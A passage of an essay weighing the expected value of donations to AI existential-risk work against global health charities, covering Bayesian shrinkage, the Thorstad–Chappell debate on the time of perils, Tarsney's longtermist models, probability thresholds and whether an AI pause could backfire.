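The first and last estimates differ by a factor of 1.5 million before shrinkage, but only by about 4 after it if the error is three orders of magnitude. Shrinkage makes Salamon's estimate far less favorable and Jones's more favorable. The donor's prior alone implies an average of $32,000 per life, because a few very good projects would save most of the lives, and a rough estimate cannot move her far from that average in either direction.

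Allowing for a flawed argument made almost no difference. With an error of two orders of magnitude, the final figure for Jones's model would have been $43,000 instead of $45,000 if she had used 10 per cent instead of 7.6 per cent.

Only Salamon's estimate beats $4,500 per life, and only if its error is two orders of magnitude or less. Two orders seems optimistic, since Salamon multiplied several guesses and the crucial one is the least certain. If the donor also thinks there is an even chance that the whole approach would achieve nothing, the cost per life at two orders of error rises from $2,600 to $5,300, which is above $4,500. This doubt should be added only if the error of two orders does not already include it.

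The result depends even more on the median of her prior. With a median of $45,000 per life and an error of three orders of magnitude, the three estimates become about $1,200, $3,600 and $4,800. AI work then looks better than the vaccination programme on the first two estimates and about equal to it on the third. No record of past AI grants shows whether the typical one is ten, a hundred or a thousand times worse than a top health charity, so the donor has to rely on evidence about the particular project.

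### What Karnofsky conceded

In a comment on the 2013 reply, Karnofsky agreed that "Bayesian adjustment does not defeat existential risk charity", and said he always had. He thought it defeats only charities that rely on the size of the stakes without arguing strongly that they can have an impact. He thought that he and the reply's author both wanted donors to support an existential risk charity only if it made a strong overall case, though they might disagree about how strong the case must be and probably disagreed about whether MIRI had made one.

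This is a smaller claim than readers of his 2011 posts might have expected, since his normal model seems to leave little hope for a charity whose main evidence is a rough calculation. But a charity can add other evidence, for example that its earlier research changed how companies build AI systems, or that independent experts who examined its plan expect it to work.

To reduce the error much, new evidence has to concern the most uncertain factor. The 2013 reply pointed out that more observations of one step in a process have limited value if the other steps stay uncertain. Ten more surveys about the probability of catastrophe would barely change the donor's total error of two orders of magnitude. If she instead learned, to within a factor of 10, what share of the risk a project removes, the error would fall to about 1.1 orders of magnitude and the weight on the estimate would rise from about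 20 per cent to 46 per cent.

Karnofsky also worried that many readers thought a tiny chance of success was enough to make a charity outstanding. Yudkowsky, who based his own case on at least a medium chance of making a difference, asked who these people were. Another reader replied that any reasonable person who heard "8 lives saved per dollar donated" would put it in the same category as Pascal's mugging.

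Salamon put the chance of catastrophe at a moderate 7 per cent, but on her figures a gift of $100 has only about a 1 in 9 million chance of preventing it. A donor who funds a hundredth of a useful research paper is in much the same position as a voter in a large election, who may have good reason to vote despite the small chance of deciding the result. The small chance is not a reason against giving if there is good evidence that the work as a whole succeeds.

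Scott Alexander sided with Yudkowsky in *Stop Adding Zeroes*, a 2015 Slate Star Codex reply to the journalist Dylan Matthews. Matthews had complained that a donor cannot tell whether giving $1,000 to MIRI lowers the risk by 10⁻¹⁷ or by 10⁻⁶⁶, although the case for giving depends on it. Alexander answered that the AI risk movement generally agrees that arguments from such tiny probabilities are shaky, and neither depends on them nor uses them very often. Neither he nor Karnofsky gave a count of advocates, so their disagreement about what most supporters believe rests on impressions.

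Alexander also argued that nobody should take a probability of 10⁻⁶⁶ seriously. To show how small it is, he imagined an AI researcher who, just before disaster, is sucked up by a tornado, struck by a meteorite and blown up by terrorists. The researcher has also just won the lottery for the second time, on the day an unlikely pair of candidates tie in a presidential election. Multiplying rough probabilities for these events gives 10⁻⁶⁵, ten times Matthews's smaller number. Alexander said that people who invent probabilities should at least check that they are remotely believable.

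His check works against 10⁻⁶⁶, but a donor who counts only present people has to distinguish between probabilities that are much closer together. To match aid at $4,500 per life, her $1,000 has to lower the probability of catastrophe by about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. Even Matthews's larger number is almost 3 million times too small. Greaves and MacAskill's assumption implies a reduction of 10⁻¹¹ for each $1,000, and Jones's inputs imply about 10⁻¹³. Comparisons with tornadoes or lotteries don't make either figure more believable than the other, yet the first implies a cost of $12,500 per life and the second more than $1 million.

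### The record of AI forecasts

Some donors are sceptical of work on AI risk because they expect AI to progress slowly, a forecast that can be tested. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent benchmark performance suggests its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

A donor who shared those expectations should revise them, and perhaps raise her probability of catastrophe as well. If she raises that probability from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, every estimate of lives saved rises tenfold. That could decide a close comparison with aid, but it would make up only a small part of the gap between Salamon's estimate and Jones's.

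Benchmark scores measure what AI systems can do, so the forecasting record tests priors about AI but not priors about how much a donation reduces the danger. Faster progress could raise or lower a donation's effect. It leaves less time for research to produce results, and it may attract other funders who take the best projects. But it also lets researchers try out safety methods on systems closer to the ones they worry about, which could make each dollar more effective.

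To test a prior about donations, funders would have to record what they expect each AI grant to change and check whether it did, as GiveWell has begun to do for health programmes. They can observe some of the steps before a catastrophe, even though they cannot observe one that didn't happen. For the plan to publish 100 papers, someone could ask researchers who read the papers whether they now take safety more seriously, and check whether those researchers build their systems differently.

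## Can a small chance of a vast future carry the whole estimate?

On most estimates that count only people alive today, work on AI risk costs more per life saved than GiveWell's top charities. A donor who also counts future generations may reach a different result, because preventing a catastrophe protects everyone who would live afterwards. The number of people protected depends on how soon another catastrophe would follow.

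### The simple model

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, studied this with a model that he took from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Thorstad, a philosopher then at Oxford, later published a revised version of the paper as *High risk, low reward*. The model assumes that every century humanity survives has the same value, v, and that every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. To find the expected value of the future, multiply v by the chance of surviving one century, then two, then three, and add everything up:

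v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one, but at 0.1 per cent it is worth 999.

Now suppose someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks as they are. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v for this century and v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, which makes v/r in total. The gain is therefore

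f × r × v/r = f × v

The value of cutting the risk by a given proportion does not depend on r, because a higher risk leaves more danger to remove but shortens the future that the action protects in the same proportion. Halving the risk is worth half a century of value, or 0.5v, whether the risk is 20 per cent or 2 per cent. Cutting a 20 per cent risk by a hundredth of itself, to 19.8 per cent, is worth 0.01v. Uncertainty about the level of the constant risk therefore does not change a donor's estimate.

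A donation looks even less valuable at high risk if it lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.5v if the risk is 0.2 per cent, but only 0.005v if it is 20 per cent.

Someone who believes in astronomical stakes might object that later centuries will be more valuable than this one. If the second century is worth 2v, the third 3v and so on, removing a tenth of a 20 per cent risk is worth 0.5v instead of 0.1v. Thorstad also tried values that grow with the square of time and with its cube, which might describe a civilization spreading through space in all directions. The same action is then worth 4.5v with the square and 60.5v with the cube. These values are still small compared with the 75 million v that cubic growth gives when the risk is 0.2 per cent per century. A belief in astronomical stakes is therefore hard to reconcile with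 a belief that the risk is high and will stay high.

Work on AI risk can still be a good use of money if the risk is constant. Greaves and MacAskill supposed that $1 billion would reduce the risk by 0.001 percentage points. If the total risk is 10 per cent in every century, that reduction is worth a ten-thousandth of v. With ten billion lives in a century, this equals a million lives at $1,000 each, which is cheaper than any of GiveWell's top charities if a future life counts as much as a present one. Thorstad accepts that such work could be quite valuable, but disputes the claim that its value is astronomical.

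### If the danger passes

Many people who think the risk is currently high expect it to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilization has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control it. A civilization that gets through this period is relatively safe.

Suppose the dangerous period lasts N centuries, counting this one, and the risk then drops to q per century for good. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is now worth

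f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − q)/q

The first part is the gain during the dangerous period and never exceeds f × v. The second part is the gain afterwards, which is the extra chance of surviving this century, times the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries, times the value of the safe future. The table shows the value of cutting a 20 per cent risk by one hundredth, to 19.8 per cent.

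| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 0.2v | 2v | 2,000v |
| 5 centuries | 0.09v | 0.8v | 820v |
| 10 centuries | 0.04v | 0.3v | 270v |
| 20 centuries | 0.01v | 0.04v | 29v |
| 50 centuries | 0.01v | 0.01v | 0.05v |

The stakes are enormous only in the upper right of the table, where the danger ends soon and almost completely. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, humanity will probably not survive until the safe period, whatever anyone does now.

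In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad examined three reasons to expect such a fall in risk and found none of them convincing. The first is that humanity will grow wiser. Sagan and Ord both hoped so, but neither explained how wisdom would reduce the risk by several orders of magnitude. Wisdom might bring greater unity between countries. A government that represents a twentieth of the world's people would have 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction if it acted for all of them, but cutting the risk from 20 per cent to one in a million requires a 200,000-fold reduction.

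The second reason is economic. Leopold Aschenbrenner built a model in which people who are already rich gain little from consuming more and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety and the risk eventually falls towards zero. Thorstad objected that consumption drives the risk in this model, whereas the dangers that worry most pessimists come from new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would prefer to let others pay for it.

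The third is settling other planets, which would protect humanity against asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts the total natural risk this century at 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for total existential risk. Thorstad doubted that a few colonists on Mars would be safe from a hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside a fourth reason as raising too many questions for one paper. Advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period by putting civilization under the control of something able to manage the remaining risks. This may be the most relevant of the four reasons for a donor who works on AI risk, since the technology she fears would also make the future safe.

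### One per cent of a vast future

Suppose the donor finds Thorstad's doubts convincing and gives 99 per cent of her credence to constant risk. She gives the other 1 per cent to a danger that ends after this century, with a later risk of one in a million. For her cut in the 20 per cent risk, the expected gain is

0.99 × 0.01v + 0.01 × 2,000v ≈ 20v

This is about 2,000 times the answer from constant risk alone, and nearly all of it comes from the case she considers unlikely. She would have to lower her credence in that case to about 1 in 200,000 for the two cases to contribute equally. For Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion, with a risk of 10 per cent this century, the same 1 per cent credence lowers the cost per life from $1,000 to about $1.

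The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell made this argument in October 2025, advising readers to "rule high stakes in, not out". He extended Ord and colleagues' point about flawed arguments to models of the future. Even 99 per cent credence in a model that implies low stakes does not establish that the expected stakes are low, because what happens in the other 1 per cent may be worth far more. Thorstad had called the arguments for the time of perils inconclusive, and his 2022 abstract called the hypothesis "probably false". Chappell answered that neither claim is enough to show that the stakes are low in expectation. A critic has to show that every scenario with very high stakes is vanishingly improbable, or that some equally probable disaster cancels it out.

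Chappell had already replied to Thorstad in 2023, and Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, called that reply persuasive. He also thought that Eric Schwitzgebel had made the same mistake. Schwitzgebel's *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* argues, among other things, that the chance of doing any good in a billion years is negligible because probabilities compound over time. If each century has a 1 per cent chance of wiping out the effect of an action, the chance that the effect lasts a billion years is about 1 in 10 to the power of 43,600. But the chance is that small only if we are certain of the rate. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the rate is instead one in 100 million per century. At that rate, the effect has a 90 per cent chance of lasting, so its overall chance is about 0.9 per cent.

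The value of the future has no upper limit, so the result of Chappell's argument depends on how large a future the donor is willing to consider and how probable she thinks it is.

### The nontrivial probability gambit

Thorstad replied in December 2025 by describing a "nontrivial probability gambit". Someone using it answers criticism of an extraordinary hypothesis by giving the hypothesis a probability such as 1 per cent, without new evidence, and then relies on the size of the payoff to keep the expected value high. One of his examples was a blogger who gave Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵² future lives a 0.01 per cent chance of being right, which still leaves 10⁴⁸ lives in expectation.

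He objected that anyone can name hypotheses of this kind. The most familiar example is the reply to Pascal's wager that a god might equally well punish believers. He then invented a mirror image of the time of perils, the "time of carols", in which somebody ties up all future people and makes them listen to Christmas carols forever. If survival leads to that, preventing extinction does enormous harm.

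The time of carols would cancel the time of perils in the donor's calculation only if the two were about equally probable, assuming that each carol-filled century is as bad as an ordinary one is good. Thorstad did not claim that they are, and said he would happily put the probability of the time of carols below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. He wanted to show that being possible doesn't justify giving a hypothesis a 1 per cent probability, and that the only way to choose between such stories is to argue about how plausible they are.

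He also argued that the time of perils hypothesis requires risk to be very high now, to fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then to stay low without exception for perhaps a million or a billion years. He found it far from obvious that all this together deserves a probability of 1 per cent, or even 10⁻¹⁵.

The donor's example already assumes that the risk is high now, which leaves three claims. If she gives each a 20 per cent probability, assuming the ones before it are true, the probability that all three are true is 0.8 per cent, which adds 16v. If she gives each 1 per cent, that probability is one in a million, which adds 0.002v, less than the 0.01v from constant risk. The two contributions are equal when each claim gets about 1.7 per cent.

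Thorstad also objected that people use the gambit repeatedly. They may use it for the time of perils, then for a huge future population, and again for the ethical theory that makes all those lives count. Each 1 per cent probability divides the expected value by a hundred, so three of them reduce 2,000v to 0.002v, unless the later assumptions also make the payoff larger.

### The exchange in the comments

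Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had been explaining how expected values work, and had used 1 per cent as an illustration for readers with similar priors. He did think the time of perils hypothesis had a non-negligible probability, and mentioned Carl Shulman's argument that humanity would be stable if it survived the next few centuries, but his post had not tried to persuade anyone who disagreed. He also rejected the idea that only his side had to produce evidence, since Thorstad's confidence that some things will not happen for centuries seemed to him an extraordinary claim too.

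Thorstad answered that academic readers already know that uncertainty matters. He left his own probability out of the paper because he had not given enough grounds for one, and he expected readers to judge for themselves how badly the arguments failed. Chappell maintained that this left out the crucial question of whether the probability is negligible.

Chappell is right about the arithmetic. In the donor's example, a reader can consider the time of perils 99.9 per cent likely to be false and still get most of her expected value from it. But the arithmetic doesn't justify giving it the remaining 0.1 per cent. David Mathers, another commenter, thought the dispute was really about that number, and said he would probably side with Chappell against anyone who put it below 1 in 10,000. In the example, a probability of 1 in 10,000 adds 0.2v, which is 20 times what constant risk gives but far from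 astronomical.

Commenters also disagreed about the carols. One took the time of perils more seriously than the carols because it is less specific, since risk could fall in many ways, and because people have argued for at least its first half, that the risk is high now. The commenter's main reason was that people generally don't want humanity to die out, so they may work to keep the risk low for a very long time, whereas few will ever work to bring about endless carols. This is the kind of evidence Thorstad asked for, although it concerns what people will want and not whether they will succeed. Another commenter pointed out that Chappell had dismissed the carols without giving them a probability, much as Thorstad had dismissed the time of perils.

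A third commenter thought that people respond to astronomical stakes but not to the astronomically low weights those stakes call for. He imagined asking seven-year-olds how gravity weakens with distance. Some would choose the correct exponent, −2, and others would choose −20 or −200. Anyone who cautiously gave each wrong answer a weight of 3 per cent would get an average of about −9, which plenty of evidence contradicts. Chappell said he treats Pascal's mugging similarly, taking a huge promised payoff as a reason to assign a proportionately tiny probability. But he found the stakes of existential risk much more credible than the mugger's.

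The same commenter argued that a vast future may be fairly likely and still be very hard to make more likely, a problem that more confidence in that future would not solve. In the extreme case, preventing extinction this decade could postpone it by only a second, which for ten billion people adds 317 years of life in total. The donor's 2,000v assumes that when her money prevents a catastrophe this century, humanity goes on to reach the safe period.

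### Who is being overconfident?

A commenter on Chappell's original post tried to show that either side can look overconfident. Person A gives the time of perils a 10 per cent chance and person B gives it 10⁻²⁰, so B seems absurdly overconfident. The commenter then considers the chance that humanity dies out in the 50th century from now if it has survived until then. B can say 1 in 1,000, but A has to give a far smaller number, at least in the worlds where the danger has passed, so A now seems overconfident.

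Chappell suggested that A could also say 1 in 1,000 and let the risk halve every century after that. The commenter replied that the risk in the 100th century would then be about 10⁻¹⁸, which again sounds overconfident. But he later withdrew the objection. If the risk in the Nth century is about 1 in N, it isn't implausibly small for any century, and the expected length of the future is still infinite.

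This helps A less than it seems to, because the sum grows very slowly. If the risk of extinction is 50 per cent in the first century and 1 in (N + 1) in the Nth, humanity can expect to survive only about 16 centuries over the next billion years. If the risk falls slightly faster, to 1 in 2N, it can expect about 3,600. Two people could therefore agree about the risk today, put the risk in the 50th century at 2 per cent and 1 per cent, and disagree by a factor of more than 200 about the value of preventing extinction. No forecasting record reaches that far, so the donor cannot find out which of them is right.

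### Tarsney's two models

Tarsney (2023), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, put this kind of uncertainty into the model from the start. He compared two ways to spend $1 million. One buys health programmes that produce 10,000 years of healthy life. The other reduces existential risk, and he counted only its effects more than 1,000 years from now.

He deliberately chose numbers unfavourable to the second option. He assumed that if everyone worked only on survival for 1,000 years, they would raise the chance of surviving that long by at least 1 percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Greaves and MacAskill's assumption about AI implies that the same money reduces the risk by 10⁻⁸, which is 500,000 times as much.

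The benefit then lasts until some event makes it irrelevant. Humanity may die out anyway, or another intelligent species may replace it if it has already gone. If such events happen at a rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt), so the rate works like a discount on the future. (Tarsney's r is a yearly rate and includes replacement, unlike Thorstad's.) The expected value of the gift is

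2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × ∫ (value per year at time t) × e^(−rt) dt

In the first of his models, humanity stays on Earth and the value per year is constant. The gift beats the health programmes only if r is below about 1.2 in 100 million per year, or one such event every 83 million years. In the second, people spread to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million people at each star. The number of stars they reach grows with the cube of time, and the gift beats the health programmes if r is below about 1 in 7,400 per year.

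The result so far is mixed, but it rests on single guesses. Tarsney next asked how little credence someone could reasonably give to more favourable assumptions. He proposed at least 1 in 1,000 for space settlement. If humanity settles space, he gave at least another 1 in 1,000 to a rate of one in a million or less, and one in a million to "Dyson spheres", which would capture a star's energy to run vast numbers of simulated minds. The table shows the minimum value of the gift relative to the health programmes, which are set at 1. The last column multiplies the credence by the 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance that the money makes a difference.

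| Favourable assumptions | Minimum credence | Value of the gift | Chance that the money matters in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space settlement | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00001 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Settlement and a low rate | 1 in a million | 47 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Settlement and Dyson spheres | 1 in a billion | 1,100 | 2 × 10⁻²³ |
| All of these | 1 in a trillion | 160 billion | 2 × 10⁻²⁶ |

In the last three rows, the gift has a much higher expected value than the health programmes. But the 160 billion comes almost entirely from an outcome with a probability of 2 × 10⁻²⁶, and without such cases the gift is worth about a hundred-thousandth as much as the programmes. Tarsney himself found this uncomfortable.

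Tarsney's minimum credences can be disputed in the same way as Chappell's 1 per cent. An anonymous reviewer of the paper suggested a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for the Dyson spheres, which would remove their contribution to the estimate. Tarsney thought this was overconfident, because the technology seems feasible and future people would have reasons to want the energy, but he admitted that the choice of probability was partly subjective.

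The case also depends more on tiny probabilities when the money removes less risk. If $1 million raises the chance of surviving the next 1,000 years by 10⁻⁸, the gift beats the health programmes even if humanity never leaves Earth, as long as r is below 0.6 per cent per year (a risk of about 45 per cent per century). A donor who accepts Greaves and MacAskill's figure therefore hardly needs to rely on a vast future, provided that the people her money saves from AI would also survive everything else for 1,000 years. If she accepts Tarsney's much lower figure, her case depends heavily on that future.

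### Ignoring very small probabilities

Some philosophers respond by changing the decision rule to treat any probability below some threshold as zero, however large the payoff. According to Thorstad, the Marquis de Condorcet put the threshold at around 1 in 100,000 in the eighteenth century, the mathematician Émile Borel later suggested one in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton recently proposed 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Any of these thresholds would protect a donor from a mugger if she considers the probability of his story to be below it.

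Shrinkage and the allowance for argument failure change what the donor believes about the payoff or its probability, and she then multiplies as before. A threshold leaves her beliefs unchanged but drops the least probable outcomes from the sum. Suppose she assigns a one-in-a-million probability to a time of perils that ends after this century, with a risk of one in a billion from then on. In that scenario, her cut in the 20 per cent risk is worth 2 million v, so the scenario adds 2v to her expected value. If new evidence makes it five times as probable, it adds 10v. If she ignores everything below 1 in 100,000, the scenario adds nothing at either probability. Once its probability reaches 1 in 100,000, its contribution jumps from zero to 20v.

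The main drawback of a threshold is that it can rule out a large benefit that comes in small pieces. If 100,000 donors could each lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 100 million, each gift would save 80 lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. Together the gifts would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points and save 8 million lives in expectation. But with a threshold of one in a million, each donor should consider her own gift worthless, so nobody would give. By the same reasoning, 100,000 companies could each ignore the 1 in 100 million chance of a disaster that they add.

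A natural reply is to apply the threshold to what all the donors do together, as Greaves and MacAskill do in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They point out that cyclists sensibly wear helmets against a one-in-a-million risk of dying, roughly the risk of a 35-mile ride. The $1 billion of AI spending they consider has a larger chance, 1 in 100,000, of averting a catastrophe, so it would seem odd to call that spending fanatical. For a single gift of $1,000, the chance is 10⁻¹¹, which is below Borel's threshold but above Monton's. Anyone who uses a threshold therefore has to say whose actions she is adding together, since the rule doesn't specify this.

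Thorstad thought that even the combined probability could fall too low. The $1 billion must avert a catastrophe, the time of perils must be real, and the donor must be right about several disputed ethical questions. Multiplying 1 in 100,000 by three more probabilities of 1 in 10,000 each would give 10⁻¹⁷, below Monton's threshold.

Tarsney suggested measuring how much a choice depends on extreme outcomes. He would rank each option's possible results from worst to best, remove the same amount of probability from both ends, and see how much must be removed before a different option has the highest expected value. On his cautious assumptions, the advantage of reducing existential risk could depend on probabilities of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. If a donation had a one-in-ten-million chance of making a difference, and the assumptions favouring risk reduction were each more likely than not, the amount removed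 might have to be 10⁻⁸ or more. He did not know at what point, if any, a donor should stop trusting expected value.

Tarsney has also developed an alternative to a fixed threshold. It requires a donor to choose an option if, for every level of value, that option gives the world at least as good a chance of reaching that level as the alternatives do, and a better chance for some levels. Because so much good and bad will happen whatever she does, even a small chance of an enormous benefit can often meet this condition. Where it does not, she may ignore the small probability. Tarsney guesses that the rule requires her to reduce existential risk when that has the higher expected value, but he considers the case borderline and says that other reasonable probability estimates could reverse this conclusion.

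## What if the action does harm, or its rivals also affect the long run?

So far, we have assumed that the donor's money either reduces the risk of extinction or achieves nothing. But it could also increase the risk. A heavier discount may not account for that, because making an estimate smaller does not change its sign.

If the prior mean is zero, meaning no effect, shrinkage multiplies the estimate by a fraction between 0 and 1, so a positive estimate stays positive however rough it is. A donor who expects such projects to do some harm on average has a negative prior mean, which can turn a positive estimate into a negative posterior mean. Suppose her prior has mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1, and the estimate is 4. If the estimate's standard error is 1, the posterior mean is 1.75. If the standard error is 3, the estimate gets a tenth of the weight and the posterior mean is −0.05.

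An action with a positive posterior mean can still have a large chance of doing harm. With Karnofsky's normal prior, an estimate of 10 with an error of 10 gives a posterior mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 1, so there is a 46 per cent chance that the true value is below zero. A log-normal prior rules out harm because it has no negative values. The donor who used a logarithmic scale to shrink the estimated costs per life saved by AI work therefore assumed that no project in the field does harm.

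Allowing for the chance that the argument is unsound turns a positive expected value negative if the action would do enough harm in that case. If the argument has a 50 per cent chance of being sound, a harm as large as the promised benefit cancels it. If the chance is 10 per cent, a harm one ninth as large is enough to cancel it.

### A 55 per cent chance of doing good

Suppose an action has a 55 per cent chance of a large gain, G, and a 45 per cent chance of an equal loss. Its expected value is

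0.55 × G − 0.45 × G = 0.1G

If the true chance of a gain is 50 per cent, the expected value is zero, and if it is 45 per cent, the expected value is −0.1G. An error of five percentage points therefore removes the whole benefit. The same error would matter much less if the action could only succeed or do nothing, since the expected value would fall only from 0.55G to 0.50G.

If G is a tenth of its estimate, the action is a tenth as good as estimated, but it is still worth doing if it takes few resources. The astronomical size of the future cannot settle whether the action helps or harms, because it makes the possible gain and the possible loss equally enormous.

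A modest doubt about the argument can eliminate the five-point margin above 50 per cent. If the case for the action has a one in five chance of being flawed, and a flawed case would leave only a 30 per cent chance of a gain, the overall chance of a gain is 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 30% = 50%.

Research into whether the action helps or harms can be very valuable in such cases. Suppose a study would identify this correctly 80 per cent of the time. If the donor can wait for the study and acts only if the result is favourable, her expected gain is 0.44G − 0.09G, or 0.35G, which is three and a half times what she expects if she acts without it.

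### Direction and scale

The 2013 reply to Karnofsky considered only charities whose effects were mostly positive. A commenter objected that people cause the danger from AI, so giving money to some groups could increase it, and that a charity's own list of its benefits leaves out the harms. The reply's author agreed that the argument did not address this, and passed on a suggestion from Carl Shulman to treat an action's value as the product of two separate quantities:

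value = direction × scale

The direction follows a normal distribution with substantial probability below zero, and the scale is always positive and has a fat tail. Their product can therefore be hugely positive or hugely negative. A log-normal prior excludes negative values, and a normal prior makes values that extreme practically impossible.

If direction and scale are independent, the expected value is the mean direction times the mean scale. In the table, the direction has a standard deviation of 1 and the scale is log-normal with a median of 1.

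| Mean direction | Chance that the action helps | Expected value, scale spread of 1 order of magnitude | Expected value, scale spread of 2 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 28 | 81,000 |
| 0.13 | 55% | 1.8 | 5,200 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| −0.13 | 45% | −1.8 | −5,200 |

A health programme supported by good trials might belong in the first row, and a speculative intervention in one of the others. If the mean direction is exactly zero, as Ord and colleagues thought it was for dropping a pencil, the scale makes no difference.

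Evidence about an effect's scale isn't evidence about its direction, so the donor has to shrink her estimates of the two separately. If her prior for the direction has a mean of zero, and a rough argument suggests a direction of 1 with an error of 3, her mean for the direction becomes 0.1. She should then expect a tenth of the effect the argument implies, whatever the scale.

Direction and scale may not be independent, since a project powerful enough to change the course of AI may have more ways to go wrong. Most of the expected value in the table comes from rare cases of very large scale, so even a slight tendency for those cases to be harmful greatly reduces it. In the 55 per cent row, with a scale spread of one order of magnitude, a correlation of only −0.06 between direction and the logarithm of scale reduces the expected value to zero.

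### Could a pause in AI development backfire?

People who take the danger from AI seriously disagree about whether pausing its development would reduce that danger. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building AI far more capable than humans to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Under many of the assumptions he tried, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and pause briefly before fully deploying it. He adds that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. For example, work might move to less careful developers or into the military, or computing power might build up during the pause and cause a sudden jump when it ends.

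Bostrom counts only people who already exist, so even a well-run pause does considerable harm in his analysis. About 1.8 people die every second, or 57 million a year. If advanced AI would prevent all those deaths, a one-year pause would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points to save as many present lives as it loses. If future generations also count, the harm from delay is trivial by comparison. Bostrom calculated in an earlier paper that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

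Toby Ord supports a moratorium on superintelligence but sees ways it could backfire. In a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he mentioned a political backlash, a build-up of computing power, and many developers just below the permitted level, ready to race when the ban is lifted. But he also thought a long moratorium might come to seem normal, discourage speculative investment and become easier to maintain, and that governments could extend it to the few companies that make essential chipmaking equipment.

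Part of the disagreement is about timing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to separate the danger of using a powerful system from the danger of building a stronger one. A pause stops the second but prolongs the first, so it reduces the total only if researchers learn enough in the meantime to make later systems safer. In Gan's numerical example, if researchers learned nothing about safety, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as a proposed monthly limit allows. At the assumed rate of progress, removing that excess would take at least 17 months even if a developer put all its computing power into safety research. Timing matters because early research protects every later system and a late pause cannot undo the dangers that came before it.

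Later safety research may be more productive, which favours waiting. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 proposal, rejects waiting because nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities.

The value of an action also depends on what rivals do. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading developer and a follower. In its model, if only the leader pauses, the follower overtakes it after about 12 months. The chance of catastrophe is 6.7 per cent if both keep to a 24-month pause and 80 per cent if they race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes rivals more likely to race, so the leader cannot treat their speed as fixed.

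A commenter on the forum version of Bostrom's paper objected that several of his examples describe a pause that fails, so they are not arguments against one that works. But a donor can only fund a campaign for a pause, which may lead to either kind. If a working pause lowers the risk by g percentage points and a failed one raises it by b, the campaign does more good than harm if the chance of a working pause is above b/(g + b).

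*Agreements Have a Clock* puts the risk without a pause at 80 per cent and estimates that a pause both sides keep would lower it by 73 points. A bad pause could add at most 20 points, and even in that worst case the campaign is worthwhile if it has more than a 21 per cent chance of producing the good pause. For someone who puts the risk without a pause at 5 per cent, a good pause can remove at most 5 points. If a bad pause would add 5 points, the required chance rises to at least 50 per cent. People who are already very worried about AI therefore have less reason than sceptics to fear a backfire, even if both groups agree on how often pauses go wrong.

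The models cannot determine which of these people is right. Gan takes the scenario's 75 per cent risk at full speed from the judgement of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and notes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

### Merit compared with other actions

The donor's alternatives may also have long-run effects. These effects matter to Karnofsky's argument because his prior, as he stressed in his 2013 comment, was about how good an action is compared with other possible actions, not how many lives it saves.

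In his example, action A has a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of saving 10³⁰ lives, and action B has a 50 per cent chance of saving one. A looks 2 × 10²⁰ times as good. The donor could be wrong because A is less likely to work than she thinks, or because she has underestimated B or left out some of its consequences. If B also adds 10⁻¹² to the chance of saving the 10³⁰ lives, it saves 10¹⁸ lives in expectation, and A is only 100 times as good, even though the estimate for A has not changed.

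Karnofsky suspected that people who rely on tiny chances of enormous payoffs tend to neglect these "flow-through effects", the ways helping one person leads to help for others. He also expected that arguments nobody had thought of yet would usually bring the ratio closer to normal.

Nick Beckstead made a similar point in a comment on the same post. He proposed defining the prior over all the good an action does, including ripple effects such as faster development or a change in existential risk. If humanity has a decent chance of shaping a vast future, those effects could be large, and work aimed directly at existential risk need not be many orders of magnitude better than other work.

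Beckstead described strategies ranging from narrow ones, such as deflecting an asteroid, to broad ones, such as economic growth, help for the poor and education for talented young people. He suspected that global health was not the best of them, but did not find this obvious. The 2013 reply agreed that the differences were no longer astronomical once ripple effects were counted. Its guess was still that direct work was better, because so few people had thought carefully about existential risk that some easy opportunities probably remained.

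Brian Tomasik, an essayist on altruism, doubts that any charity has more than hundreds of times the expected value of another. He thinks a factor of 10³⁰ is almost impossible, since everything people do now may affect the whole future. In his example, charity A scores 1,000 on its main purpose and charity B scores 1. On three side effects, A scores 10, 40 and −20, and B scores 0.5, 6.5 and −1. The totals are 1,030 and 7, so the ratio falls from 1,000 to about 147.

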